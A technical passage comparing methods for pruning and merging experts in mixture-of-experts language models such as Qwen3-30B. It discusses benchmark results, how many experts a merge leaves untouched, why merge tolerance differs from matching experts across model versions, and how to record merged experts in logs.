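The paper's pruning method, REAP, scores each expert by its gate weight times the length of its output vector, averaged over the tokens it receives, and deletes the lowest-scoring experts. The next table compares REAP with merging when each method halves the number of experts, without further training.

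| Method | Qwen3-30B: coding | Maths | Multiple choice | GLM-4.5-Air: coding | Maths | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| M-SMoE | 39.7 | 83.1 | 45.1 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| HC-SMoE | 36.4 | 72.8 | 54.2 | 41.9 | 70.0 | 56.4 |
| REAP | 54.1 | 85.7 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 85.7 | 55.4 |

Merging by outputs does reasonably well on multiple-choice questions but falls well behind when the model has to write code or solve problems. A multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of given answers, while errors can accumulate over long generated text. But M-SMoE was slightly better than REAP at creative writing on Qwen3-30B (72.5 against 71.8), and nearly level with it in mathematics when the number of experts was cut by only a quarter.

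#### How many experts a merge leaves alone

Lasby and colleagues also found that HC-SMoE leaves many experts unmerged and puts most of the others into a few clusters of dozens each, which is close to pruning. *SLEM* gives a formula for how many experts merging leaves untouched. Reducing $N$ experts by $R$ with $M$ merged groups leaves $N - R - M$ untouched, so fewer, larger groups leave more experts as they were. For example, merging one group of 17 reduces 64 experts to 48 and leaves 47 untouched, while merging 16 pairs gives the same reduction but leaves only 32 untouched.

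When Kim and colleagues limited HC-SMoE to merging experts in pairs at a 25% reduction, the average score on the mathematics and coding benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 2.5 for LFM2 and from 45.6 to 19.7 for ERNIE. If the method's similarity measure had found many interchangeable pairs, the scores should have fallen much less. Setting the weights of the largest merged experts to zero would show directly whether they do anything useful.

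#### Replies to the objection

LorExperts and NAMEx avoid the loss of control by keeping a separate contribution from every expert. At about 50% compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B, LorExperts with eight protected experts had a perplexity of 11.8 and scored 53.7 on MMLU, while REAP had a perplexity of 34.1 and scored 32.1. But on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, deleting the least used experts gave a lower perplexity than any version of LorExperts. These tests also measure only perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy, on which pruning does worst. Chakrabarti and colleagues leave tests of generated answers to future work.

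SLEM improves generation compared with other merging methods. Part of its lead may come from Kim and colleagues calibrating the other methods on web text, which Lasby and colleagues found ruins coding scores. The main comparison also includes no pruning methods. When SLEM reduced the number of ERNIE's experts by a quarter, the model's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 89.6 to 51.8. At the same reduction, REAP, a pruning method calibrated on code, lowered coding scores by an average of 1.9% across smaller models, including ERNIE. The benchmarks aren't identical, but the gap is too large to conclude from SLEM's results that merging is better than pruning.

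### What a tolerated merge says about a match

A model can still perform well after a merge even if the merged experts were not alike. The experts may be rarely used, later training may repair the damage, or the test may not depend on them. Most of these experiments also merge dozens of experts at once, so a good overall score doesn't show that any particular pair was alike.

A better test would align the units of just two experts, merge them without further training, and measure the loss on the tokens routed to either one. It needs two controls: merging each expert with a random expert that is used about as often, and deleting one of the pair. If the merge does clearly better than both controls, the two experts probably do similar things. If it doesn't, they may still do similar things, as they may when the loss barrier is high.

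Even two experts that can be merged with little loss may not be counterparts across versions. Suppose one layer has an expert for commas and another for full stops. Merging them might barely affect the model's performance, so a good grouping method puts them together. But when we compare the layer with a later version, we want to pair each expert with the one that handles the same punctuation. A measure that blurs small differences therefore helps with grouping but harms matching. Grouping can also combine any number of experts, while an expert's counterpart in another version is usually a single expert.

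In Qwen3-30B, Lasby and colleagues found that experts HC-SMoE or M-SMoE had put in one cluster were much further apart than the same expert before and after instruction tuning. For M-SMoE's clusters, this remained true after alignment. Grouping experts for merging therefore requires much less likeness than matching them between versions. A proposed match between a base model and its fine-tune is probably wrong if the two experts are only as close as two in such a cluster. The distance to the nearest other expert in the same layer is a useful yardstick, since a true counterpart should normally be closer.

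### Recording a merged expert

A merged expert has several originals, so a map that gives one old number for each new position loses information. Suppose that experts 3, 17 and 42 of layer 7, used 600, 300 and 100 times in the sample, become network 2. A complete record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Originals | Layer 7, experts 3, 17 and 42 |
| Weights in the average | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
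| Hidden units | The permutation that aligned experts 17 and 42 with expert 3 |
| Router | All three rows kept, leading to network 2 |
| Later training | None |

As with duplicated experts, a log should give both the router row and the network, here row 17 and network 2, because methods like HC-SMoE keep the old router rows.

To compare routing before and after the merge, one has to translate the old expert numbers into the new network numbers. The reverse translation is ambiguous without the router rows, since network 2 could stand for any of three experts. Translation can also leave a token with fewer distinct selections. If the original model selected experts 3, 17 and 25, and experts 3 and 17 are now network 2 while expert 25 is network 14, three experts become two networks. Comparing gate weights therefore works better than comparing counts. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.7 for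 network 2 and 0.3 for network 14. If the merged model gives these networks 0.6 and 0.4, the two versions share 0.6 plus 0.3, or 90% of the weight.

Shares multiply across successive merges, so if someone later averages network 2 equally with another network, expert 3's share falls from 0.6 to 0.3. These shares describe how the weights were produced and may not reflect what the merged expert does. An expert with a share of 0.001 in a group of forty has effectively been deleted, and its old label shouldn't pass to the merged expert.

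Other methods need different entries in the record. A network made by SLEM can serve positions in two layers, so its record needs both layer numbers. It also needs the autoencoder's version, because the decoded weights are not an average of the originals. In NAMEx, the base expert passes from layer to layer and accumulates contributions from all the experts along the way. With LorExperts, every expert keeps its number, but the record should also name the dominant expert of its cluster. Members of a cluster share that expert's weights after compression, so they will look alike even if the original experts did not. Subtracting the dominant expert before comparing them removes this effect, as subtracting the dense ancestor does for upcycled experts.
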